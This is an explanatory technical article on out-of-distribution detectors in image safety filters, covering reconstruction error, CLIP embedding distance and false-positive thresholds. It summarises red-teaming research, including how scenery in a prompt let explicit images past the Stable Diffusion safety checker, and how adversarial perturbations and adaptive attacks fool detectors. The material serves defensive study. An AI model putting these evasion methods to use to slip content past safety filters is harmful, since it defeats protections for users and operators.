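# Out-of-distribution detectors in image safety filters: reconstruction error, CLIP distance and thresholds set by false-positive rate

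## What does an out-of-distribution detector do in an image safety filter?

An image safety filter checks an image before a model acts on it or a person sees it, and then passes it, blocks it, or sends it on for a closer check. Many filters look for specific content, such as nudity or a hate symbol. Developers instead fit an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on a collection of clean images, meaning images with no manipulation and no prohibited content. The detector gives each new image an anomaly score, which rises the more the image differs from that collection. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the filter blocks the image.

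"Out-of-distribution" means only "unlike the data the detector was fitted on". Detectors can measure this difference in several ways. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and gives a higher score when the copy is worse. Another uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP assigns each image a vector (an "embedding"), and the score is based on the distance between the new image's vector and the vectors of clean images.

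The detector is fitted without attack examples, so in principle it can stop an attack that nobody has tried before. But its score measures only how unfamiliar an image is. A manipulated image may score high, and so may a harmless photograph of something missing from the collection. Many of the problems with these detectors come from using unfamiliarity as a proxy for harm.

### Where the detector sits

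The simplest arrangement puts the detector in front of a single recognition model. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a chain of checks around a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the planned approach. The OOD detector then examines the image alone, the runway model runs, and a final check examines that model's internal features. The deliberately simple detector computes four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags the image if any of them falls in the extreme tail of the training values, for instance the outermost 1%. It does not check for a runway or for danger.

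Dario and colleagues also argue that an OOD detector should use only the input. If the score depends partly on the model's internal features, the operator can't tell from an alarm whether the picture was strange or the model misinterpreted an ordinary one. By that standard, many methods published as OOD detectors belong in a different category because they use the model's activations or confidence.

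The detector can also check images before they reach a vision-language assistant, a chatbot that accepts pictures along with text, because a doctored picture can steer the assistant's reply. "Clean" is harder to define here because people upload receipts, X-rays, memes and photos of food, which vary much more than landing photographs do.

In a robot or a vehicle the detector checks camera frames on their way to the controller. Here simply refusing an image is rarely enough, because the machine is already moving. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe two other responses to an alert: a request for a human operator to intervene, and a switch to a safe fallback with reduced performance. A filter therefore has three options with a flagged image:

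- block it, so that the model never processes it or the user never sees it;
- escalate it to a person or to a slower and more careful check;
- fall back to a safe action, such as slowing down or stopping.

The right option depends mostly on how serious a wrong flag is. It is worse for a driver who must take over at speed because of an odd-looking lorry than for an assistant's user, who can send another picture.

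### Close to the forbidden, or far from the clean

The Stable Diffusion safety checker is a convenient contrast, because it also works with CLIP embeddings and thresholds but applies them the other way round. Stable Diffusion is an openly available image generator, and the checker screens its output. The developers released the code without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the procedure from the source. CLIP turns the generated image into an embedding $z$. The checker compares $z$ with 17 stored vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$, each the embedding of a forbidden concept, by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold $t_i$, and the rule is

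$$\text{block if } \cos(z, c_i) > t_i \text{ for at least one } i.$$

Three further "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children, make the checker stricter: when an image lies close to one of these, the 17 thresholds drop. An OOD detector has no list of concepts. With $s(x)$ for the anomaly score of image $x$ and $t$ for the threshold, its rule is

$$\text{block if } s(x) > t.$$

So the checker blocks what is near something forbidden, and the OOD detector blocks what is far from everything clean.

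A content filter misses any concept left off its list. Stable Diffusion's safety checker stores 17 forbidden concepts as unlabelled vectors. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of them exactly by trying candidate words, and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the checker let through violence and gore, including violence against children. It was also easy to evade with sexual content. When a prompt asked for a naked man on a billboard above a street, about half of the explicit pictures got through, because the street scenery moved the embedding away from the forbidden concept.

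An OOD detector could block a gory image even if no one had anticipated gore, provided the clean collection held nothing similar. But it would miss prohibited content that resembles the clean images. For example, if the collection is full of beach and swimming photographs, some nudity may closely resemble them.

The false alarms also have different causes. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of them, though none were explicit. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Those false alarms are an accident of how CLIP arranges its embeddings, whereas an OOD detector that blocks a harmless picture of an unfamiliar subject is following its rule as written.

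How often does the checker err? Four measurements exist on quite different images, and they don't reduce to one number.

The most detailed evidence comes from a public contest in which people wrote innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) compared the checker with human raters on the submitted images. The checker flagged 40% of the images that the raters called unsafe and about 4% of the safe ones (1.3 out of every 29.5, calculated from the paper's table). The contest also covered violence and stereotypes, which the checker does not look for, but that can't explain all the misses. At least three of five raters marked 769 of roughly 1,500 images, about half, as sexually explicit, while the checker flagged under 30% of all images. Even if every flagged image were sexual, the checker would have missed around two-fifths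 of the sexual images.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the checker only on sexual content, where it ought to do best. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that are flagged), was 0.833 on real photographs and 0.727 on AI-generated pictures. Many of the sexual images that the checker and two similar classifiers missed were in an artistic style, and others were grids of small pictures. Artistic style may also explain part of the contest result, since the words most typical of the contest's sexually explicit submissions were names of illustrators and art websites.

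The checker did worse in the other two measurements. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) reprints figures from an earlier paper, *Unsafe Diffusion*, which reported accuracy of 0.75, precision of 0.59 and recall of 0.52. These figures imply that the checker blocked roughly 15% of the safe images, several times the share in the contest. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the checker agreed with human labels on only 59.0% of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2% for the Moderation API, the best of the three tools tested. An error rate depends on the images as well as the filter, so an OOD detector's error rate can also change a great deal when the images change.

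### Which deviations are attacks?

An image can depart from the clean collection in several ways, and only some of them involve an attacker.

The picture may show a **new subject**, a kind of thing that the collection lacks. Researchers call this a semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vehicle developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The shift is harmless in itself, and the image is clean in the sense used here, but the model behind the filter may well misclassify it.

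**A degraded picture** has fog, blur, sensor noise or darkness that changes how it looks but not its correct label (a covariate shift). This too involves no harmful intent. Hodge and colleagues point out that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never encountered. A single anomaly score cannot distinguish the two, because both may score high.

**A faint adversarial perturbation.** This is an attack. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the pixels of an image $x$, chosen so that a model $f$ gives a different answer:

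$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change too small for a person to notice.

Patches and embedded text are also attacks. A patch changes a limited area of the image as strongly as the attacker likes, and it can be a printed sticker in the real world. Embedded text places words in the image for the model to read. Both are visible but not necessarily unusual, since a sticker may cover only a small corner of an ordinary scene and many clean images contain writing.

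Harmless deviations from the training data can easily be larger than malicious ones. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), orders the types of deviation by their distance from the training data, with faint perturbations nearest and changes of style and domain further out. It distinguishes the perturbations by their malicious intent, which an anomaly score doesn't measure. Dario and colleagues go further and class adversarial attacks as errors on in-distribution images, meaning images like the training data. On that view, a separate monitor that watches the model's own behaviour should handle faint perturbations, instead of the OOD detector. Whether a particular detector catches such images has to be measured, but the classification is a good reason not to expect too much. An attacker who knows about the detector can also target it directly.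 Karunanayake and colleagues describe perturbations that make an OOD image pass as in-distribution, and others that make a normal image look OOD.

Models handle some unusual images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. In May 2016, a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Karunanayake and colleagues recount that the vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. No attacker was involved, and white trailers are common on roads.

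For this reason Dario and colleagues score their monitors by whether the runway model would have erred on a rejected image, not by whether the image was unusual. A rejection counts as a gain if the model would have been wrong and as a loss if it would have been right. Rejecting a foggy picture can then be a success, but a filter against manipulated images would be wrong to block the same picture, because it is clean. Both ways of counting are sensible, but their results are not comparable.

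### Score, threshold and error rates

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a detector by measurable rates, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Two rates do most of the work. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the filter blocks. The detection rate is the share of manipulated images that it blocks. Suppose a filter processes 1,000 clean images and 100 manipulated ones, with this result:

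| | Blocked | Passed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | false-positive rate 5% |
| Manipulated images | 70 | 30 | 100 | detection rate 70% |

Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the filter block more manipulated images, but also more clean ones. Developers usually set the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of clean images kept out of training, so that the false-positive rate matches a preset target.

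A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gives an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gives 1.

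AUROC is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, but it reveals little about how a filter performs at one particular setting. The filter in the table is a single point on its curve, and its AUROC could be anywhere between about 0.67 and 0.99, depending on the rest of the curve. Much of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that hardly anyone would use, because they would block a third or half of all clean images.

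In much OOD research, "false positive" has the opposite meaning from the one used here. The in-distribution images are the "positive" class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector wrongly accepts. The common measure FPR95 follows this convention. It is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. The filter in the table accepts 950 of 1,000 clean images, which is exactly 95%, and 30 of the 100 manipulated ones. If those manipulated images serve as the OOD test set, the filter's FPR95 is 30%, while its false-positive rate in the sense used here is 5%.

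Subtracting FPR95 from 100% gives the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. AUROC needs no conversion, because it stays the same when the two classes swap roles and the score changes sign. The images a paper uses as OOD are still worth checking, because they are often ordinary photographs from another dataset. In that case, the test includes no attacks, and FPR95 measures how well the detector recognises unfamiliar subjects.

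## How does reconstruction error mark an image as unusual?

The autoencoder method scores an image by how badly a network copies it. The network's encoder $e$ turns the image $x$ into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder $d$ builds a full-size image from the code alone. A code of 100 numbers can't store the 3,072 values of a small colour picture separately, so the network can only make a good copy if it has learned regularities in its training images. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour, and a handwritten digit consists of a few smooth strokes.

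Developers train both halves together on clean images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and nothing else. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared difference between image and copy as small as possible:

$$\min_{e,\,d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - d(e(x_i))\|_2^2 .$$

After that the network stays fixed. For a new image, the filter makes the copy $\hat{x} = d(e(x))$, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score:

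$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_p .$$

Ideally, the regularities a model learns from clean images won't fit a different kind of image, which will then come out blurred or distorted. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards small errors on clean images without rewarding large errors on other images.

How well an autoencoder detects unusual images depends heavily on the width of its code. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained each autoencoder on one digit from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They used codes of between 2 and 798 numbers and tested whether the other nine digits scored higher. For autoencoders trained on the digit 2, the AUROC (here the chance that another digit scores higher than a 2) was 0.90 with a code of 4 numbers. It fell to 0.65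 with 798 numbers, about as many as the image has pixels, because a network with a code that long can copy the pixels whatever they show. A code of 2 numbers did slightly worse than one of 4, at 0.87, probably because it was too short even for the familiar digit.

### L1 and L2

The subscript $p$ sets how the score adds up the errors of single pixels. The L1 norm sums their absolute values. The L2 norm squares them, sums the squares and takes the root, so that one large error counts for more than many small ones with the same sum. Take an image with 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and two ways in which the copy might be wrong:

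| Error in the copy | L1 | L2 | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 pixels off by 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 pixels off by 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

The widespread faint error is twice as large as the concentrated one under L1, but the concentrated error is five times as large under L2. Higher norms give even more weight to large errors, until only the largest single error counts. This is some reason to use L1 for detecting faint changes across the whole image, and L2 or a higher norm for detecting strong changes in a small area. The mean squared error, which many papers report, is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values, so it ranks images of equal size in the same order as L2.

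### Two pixels and a line

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x$ and $y$, and all clean images lie on the line $y = x$, with values between 0 and 10. The encoder can compress each clean image to one number, the average $c = (x+y)/2$, and the decoder returns $(c, c)$. This copies every clean image perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero.

The point $(3, 1)$ is off the line. Its code is 2, its copy is $(2, 2)$, and the squared error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so any threshold below 2 blocks it. The point $(100, 100)$ has the code 100 and the copy $(100, 100)$, so its error is zero, although it lies much further from every clean image than $(3, 1)$ does.

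An autoencoder can copy images that lie on a curved surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. Reconstruction error measures how far an image is from that surface, but not where on the surface it falls. The network can therefore copy an image even from a part of the surface where no clean image has ever been.

### How much a faint perturbation adds

Faint adversarial perturbations are a problem for a simpler reason: they are small compared with the errors that the autoencoder makes anyway. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the existing error on a clean image with $n$ pixel values, and let an attacker add $\delta$. If the copy doesn't change at all, so that the autoencoder reproduces none of the perturbation, the new mean squared error is

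$$\frac{1}{n}\|r + \delta\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\|r\|_2^2 + \frac{2}{n}\, r\cdot\delta + \frac{1}{n}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The middle term is close to zero if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the existing error. The last term is at most the square of the largest change to any pixel. A common limit on that change in attack research is 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which keeps the last term at or below $(8/255)^2$, or about 0.001.

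Whether 0.001 is a lot depends on the clean images. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their mean squared errors average 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The perturbation then moves an image by a third of a standard deviation, which is well within the ordinary variation from one clean picture to the next. If the clean errors also follow a bell curve, a threshold of about 0.0099 blocks 5% of clean images, with these results for stronger perturbations:

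| Change per pixel | Added mean squared error | In standard deviations | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 16/255 | 0.004 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 32/255 | 0.016 | 5.2 | almost 100% |

The added error grows with the square of the change, so detection goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect within a factor of four. These figures also overstate how well the detector works. If the autoencoder reproduces half of the perturbation, the remaining half adds only a quarter as much error. An attacker who knows the autoencoder can also look for a $\delta$ that makes the middle term negative.

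Averaging over the whole image also dilutes the error from a patch. A clearly visible patch that covers 1% of the image and changes each pixel there by 0.5 adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error, less than one standard deviation. Detectors built for patches therefore measure the error region by region.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) builds a complete defence around reconstruction error for classifiers that sort small images into ten classes. The defence is trained only on clean images. Each incoming image first goes through one or more detectors and is rejected if any of them flags it. Otherwise, the classifier receives an autoencoder's copy of the image instead of the original. The copy is meant to be closer to ordinary images and to contain less of the perturbation. Meng calls this copying step the reformer.

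MagNet has two kinds of detector. The first measures reconstruction error directly, using the L1 or L2 norm. Meng found that one detector with each norm was enough to cover both widespread and concentrated errors. This kind is weak when the error is small, so the second kind runs the classifier $f$ on both the image and its reconstruction. It compares the two lists of class probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the lists agree. Reconstruction hardly changes the classifier's answer on a clean image, but the answer on an attacked image often depends on fine details of the perturbation, so a slightly imperfect reconstruction can change it.

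This comparison needs an adjustment because classifiers tend to give one class a probability close to 100%. Suppose the raw scores for two classes are 20 and 0 on the image, and 10 and 0 on the copy. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, both pairs give the first class more than 99.99%, and the difference nearly disappears. Meng divides the raw scores by a "temperature" first. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 88% and 73%, a difference the detector can measure. Dario and colleagues want an OOD detector to use only the input, so by their standard this second detector is a monitor of the model instead.

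Meng sets the threshold on a validation set of clean images, which serves as the calibration set. Meng mistakenly writes that the threshold should be the "highest" one that keeps the false-positive rate under a chosen limit. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of blocked images, so the highest threshold that meets the limit is infinite and blocks nothing. The rule should select the lowest threshold that meets the limit, and Meng does write in the same passage that the threshold should be as low as possible.

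For MNIST, Meng used two error detectors, each allowed to block 0.1% of the validation images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, Meng used one L1 error detector with a limit of 0.5% and two divergence detectors with a limit of 1% each. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no narrow code, and its layers keep the full resolution of the image. Meng instead added random noise to the training images so that the autoencoder had to learn to clean up a picture rather than just copy it.

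MagNet handled more than 99% of the attacked images for nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and 92.0% for the tenth, which changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10 it handled between 76.3% and 100%, depending on the attack, while the undefended classifier got between 0% and 46% right. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, slightly on MNIST (from 99.4% to 99.1%) and more on CIFAR-10 (from 90.6% to 86.8%).

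These figures measure more than detection, because Meng counts an attacked image as handled if either a detector rejects it or the classifier labels its copy correctly. They can therefore include images that never fooled the classifier, and on MNIST the undefended classifier was still right 96.8% of the time under the weakest attack. In Meng's breakdown of one strong attack on CIFAR-10, the detectors catch the images when the attacker aims for a wrong answer with high confidence, because the perturbation is larger. At low confidence the perturbation is small and the detectors do little, but copying the image restores the correct label. Neither method works at its best at intermediate confidence, though the combined figure stayed above 80%. A safety filter that only blocks or passes images benefits from the detectors but not from the corrected labels.

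All of this assumes that the attacker doesn't know the autoencoder. When Meng let the attack optimise against the classifier and autoencoder together, accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images fell to zero. Meng's proposed remedy was to train eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and pick one at random for each use. An attack made for one of them then usually failed against another, and accuracy rose to about 81%. That figure depends almost entirely on how often the defence happens to pick the autoencoder the attack was made for. This happens one time in eight, and the attack succeeds. In the other seven cases the defence holds about 92.5% of the time, which gives $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$. The test didn't include an attack on all eight at once. Meng had also switched the detectors off, because the attack could model only one network at a time, so the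 experiment tests the copying step and gives only indirect evidence about reconstruction error as a score.

### The error detector on its own

A test by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, helps show how much of MagNet's success came from reconstruction error. They re-ran the error detector alone, with two autoencoders and the L1 norm, and without the copying step. They counted only attacked images that had fooled the classifier. They used 5,000 clean images to set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% on MNIST and 5% on three other datasets. Two of these were new to MagNet: SVHN, with house numbers cropped from street photographs, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes of everyday objects and animals. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector.

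| Dataset | Intended false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.2% | 78.7% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The measured false-positive rates are far below the intended 5%, so the detector blocked fewer images than planned and would have caught more attacks at a true 5%. Still, on Tiny ImageNet it blocked attacked images about as rarely as clean ones. The averages also depend on the choice of attacks, and the individual results vary enormously.

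One attack can be compared directly with the arithmetic above because it moves pixels by a fixed amount in a single step. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 0.7% of the attack's images at 8/255, 3.1% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255, a sharper jump than in the illustration. But the attack doesn't need the larger changes, since 8/255 was enough to cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 14%. Another attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, got past the detector more than 99% of the time. The detector did catch 94% of the images from an attack that places coloured squares on the picture, with changes of at least 32/255.

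The detection rate depends as much on the dataset as on the attack. Under a strong iterative attack at 8/255, it was 66% on SVHN and 0.6% on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that small distortions on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet leave reconstruction errors comparable to those of clean images. SVHN's house numbers are plain and alike, so an autoencoder can probably copy them with consistently low error, which makes the perturbation stand out. The pictures people send to an assistant are much more varied than those in SVHN or CIFAR-10, so a filter that relies on reconstruction error may work poorly there.

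Their survey also lists MagNet among the defences that later attacks circumvented. Meng had already written that MagNet's good results might simply mean the attacks of the time were too weak.

### Unfamiliar images that the autoencoder copies well

The detector often does better, as it should, on images that are plainly of a different kind, but changing the threshold can't fix all of its failures. One of the autoencoders that Denouden and colleagues trained on images of zeros, with a code of 16 numbers, copied some other digits better than it copied about half of the zeros in the test set. A threshold low enough to catch those digits would therefore also block about half of the zeros. They suggest that, as in the two-pixel example, these digits lie near the surface that the autoencoder can copy, but in a part of it far from any zero.

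Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2020), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, found a much more extreme case when they trained autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the house numbers of SVHN. With squared error as the score, an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of about 0.04, which means that in about 96% of random pairs the unfamiliar house number got a lower anomaly score than the familiar photograph. Inverting the score doesn't solve the problem, because the same method reached an AUROC of 0.97 when the two datasets were swapped.

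Yong and colleagues' Bayesian autoencoders use many plausible settings of the network's weights instead of one, so that disagreement among the resulting copies of an image can serve as a second warning sign. This didn't help here, and no combination of network and score got above about 0.61. The copies of the house numbers closely resembled the originals, and Yong and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to copy images in general and had learned little about what CIFAR-10 pictures contain.

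House numbers can be easier to copy than the training images themselves, and *READ*, a 2023 conference paper by Jiang, Ge and colleagues, relates this to the complexity of the picture. It reports that, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, unfamiliar images with simple objects or flat areas had lower errors than the familiar ones, and those of similar complexity had about the same errors. Only richer and more varied images had higher errors, as the method assumes all unfamiliar images will. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives the extreme case of an image in which every pixel is zero. If the network's layers only multiply and never add a constant, the output is also all zeros, so the copy is perfect and the score is the lowest possible.

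Some failures come from the measure of difference instead of the network. Many autoencoders for grey images use binary cross-entropy, which for a pixel $x$ and its copy $\hat{x}$ is

$$-\,x\log\hat{x} - (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x}).$$

Cross-entropy can be above zero even for a perfect copy. A black pixel ($x = \hat{x} = 0$) adds nothing to the score, while a mid-grey one ($x = \hat{x} = 0.5$) adds 0.69. A mostly black picture therefore gets a low score almost regardless of what it shows. Yong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on grey pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST digits, which have large black backgrounds. The AUROC was 0.23 with cross-entropy and 0.98 with squared error. Denouden and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, so part of their effect may have the same cause, although squared error failed badly on the house numbers.

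None of the images in these tests were harmful. A filter shouldn't block a house number, so the low score leads to the right decision, but only by accident. A harmful image with a simple composition would score just as low. An operator who relies on the detector to stop unknown kinds of prohibited content therefore can't count on unfamiliar images getting a high score.

### Repairs to the score

Denouden and colleagues add the dimension that reconstruction error ignores, namely the position of the code. They compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the codes of all training images, and measure how far a new code $c$ lies from them by the Mahalanobis distance:

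$$D_M(c) = \sqrt{(c-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(c-\mu)} .$$

For a code of one number, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose the clean codes in the two-pixel example have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Then $(100, 100)$, which the autoencoder copied perfectly, is 47.5 standard deviations away. The point $(3, 1)$ is only 1.5 away, but its reconstruction error marks it as unusual. The combined score is the sum of the distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on clean validation images so that neither dominates.

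At the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.78 to 0.84 for the digit 8. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80 with a code of only 2 numbers, but reached 0.94 with 32. The method seems to need a code long enough to keep different digits apart. It is meant to detect unfamiliar subjects, and there is little reason to expect it to work well against faint perturbations, which leave the subject the same and may barely change the code.

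Zhou puts the same idea on a more formal footing. Reconstruction error is meaningful only if the code lies in the region where clean images have their codes. Outside that region the decoder was never trained, and it may copy well or badly. The probability that an image $x$ belongs to the clean data is then a product:

$$P(x \text{ is familiar}) = F(\text{reconstruction error}) \times P(\text{code lies in the clean region}),$$

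where $F$ falls as the error rises. To make the region easy to recognise, Zhou compresses it as tightly as possible during training. But a tightly compressed code can't hold the details of a photograph, and then clean images come out badly too.

Zhou's autoencoder reconstructs features from the second-to-last layer of a trained classifier instead of pixels. These features are a list of numbers that keeps most of what distinguishes the classes and drops details such as the exact texture of a lawn. The autoencoder works layer by layer, so each decoder has to restore only what one encoding step has lost. Classifiers tend to produce features with smaller values for unfamiliar images, which also makes the reconstruction errors smaller. Zhou therefore normalises the distance between the features and their reconstruction.

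Zhou highlights an FPR95 of 0.2%, with CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of small photographs) as the familiar data and crops from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. At that rate, the detector missed one unfamiliar image in 500. This is remarkably low, but the result covers one pair of datasets, and the images the detector caught were ordinary photographs.

Jiang and colleagues keep the pixel autoencoder and change the place where the comparison happens. They run the classifier on both the image and its copy, and measure the distance between the two sets of features, $z$ and $\hat{z}$. To this they add the distance from $z$ to the centre $\mu_i$ of the nearest known class. Written so that a higher score means a stranger image, it is

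$$s(x) = \min_i D(z, \mu_i) + \lambda\, D(z, \hat{z}),$$

with a Mahalanobis or an ordinary distance for $D$, depending on whether the developer can retrain the classifier. Comparing features didn't remove the weakness for simple pictures, so the factor $\lambda$ corrects for complexity, which they estimate from how well a lossless compression program shrinks the file. If the complexity falls within the normal range of the training images, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the picture is unusually simple or unusually rich, the error counts in full. On CIFAR-10 the method reduced the average FPR95 by up to 9.8% compared with the best earlier detectors.

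The complexity factor is more a patch than a solution, because it raises the scores of very plain pictures, including blank pages and simple diagrams. Measuring error in features instead of pixels looks more promising, since a network that has learned to tell objects apart ignores much of the detail that pixel errors depend on. But these scores, like those of MagNet's second detector, depend on the classifier as well as the image. Both methods also need a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes, and a filter for an assistant that accepts any picture has no such list.

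## How does distance between CLIP embeddings mark an image as unusual?

CLIP is trained on captions instead of a fixed list of classes, so its features suit a filter that has to handle any picture. The developer runs a collection of clean images through CLIP once and keeps the resulting vectors to compare with the vector of each new image.

### Training on captions

CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector $v$, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector $c$ of the same length, 512 numbers in a common version. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million captioned images, and later open versions used two billion.

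Training works through batches of $N$ pairs. Each image in a batch has one right caption and $N-1$ wrong ones, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau)} .$$

This loss is close to zero when the image's vector has a much higher cosine similarity with its own caption than with the others. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and a second, symmetric term matches each caption to its image. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart until closeness reflects related meaning, according to *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Two photographs of different cats are close because both fit captions about cats, even if their pixels have little in common.

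CLIP's training loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so training gives their lengths no meaning. Detectors therefore compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance gives the same ranking, because $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

Unlike an autoencoder, which must be trained to copy the developer's own images, CLIP has already learned to arrange images by subject. The clean images are needed only to show which parts of that arrangement are ordinary, so the developer can leave the encoder's weights unchanged, or "frozen". *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 pretrained networks in this way. With ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data, the largest CLIP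 model detected unfamiliar images better than networks trained on ImageNet's own labels. Among CLIP models, accuracy at sorting familiar images into classes also closely predicted how well they detected unfamiliar ones ($R^2$ above 0.92 on four benchmarks). A developer with some labelled clean images can therefore choose between CLIP encoders without collecting unusual images.

### Four ways to measure the distance

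Let $z$ be the embedding of a new image, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ the embeddings of the clean images, and $\mu$ their mean. The simplest score is the **cosine distance to the clean mean**:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(x) = 1 - \cos(z, \mu).$$

Measuring an image's cosine distance from the mean clean embedding works if the clean images form one group. If half of the clean embeddings instead point at 0° and half at 80°, the mean points at 40°, where there are no clean images. Each clean image then scores $1 - \cos 40° = 0.23$, while a strange image at 40° scores 0.

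One remedy is to compute a separate mean for each class and measure an image's distance to the nearest mean. Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues did this with CLIP embeddings in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (2023). The AUROC averaged 0.98 when the unfamiliar images differed in both subject and style. It was only 0.85 when the style stayed the same, for example when six classes of one dataset were treated as familiar and the other four as unfamiliar. They also note that the method would fail if a single class consisted of several clusters.

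**Distance to the $k$-th nearest clean image** avoids means altogether:

$$s_k(x) = 1 - \cos(z, z_{(k)}),$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the clean embedding with the $k$-th highest cosine to $z$. The clean images can now form any number of groups. With $k=1$, one stray picture in the collection makes everything near it look ordinary, and a larger $k$ guards against this. The price is that a rare but legitimate subject needs at least $k$ examples.

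The **Mahalanobis distance**, which Denouden and colleagues applied to an autoencoder's codes, also works on CLIP embeddings, with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ computed from the clean embeddings. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the clean embeddings vary little. Suppose their standard deviations along two independent axes are 0.2 and 0.01. An image 0.2 from the mean along the first axis scores $0.2/0.2 = 1$, which is unremarkable. An image 0.05 from the mean along the second axis scores $0.05/0.01 = 5$, although it is four times closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

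The score is only as good as the estimate of these narrow directions. With 512 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 131,000 separate entries, and the inverse that the distance requires doesn't exist unless there are more than 512 clean images. Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, had 1,815 clean images for one of their medical benchmarks. They compressed the image features to 32 numbers and then used "shrinkage", which mixes the estimated covariance $S$ with one that is equal in all $D$ directions:

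$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{D}\,I .$$

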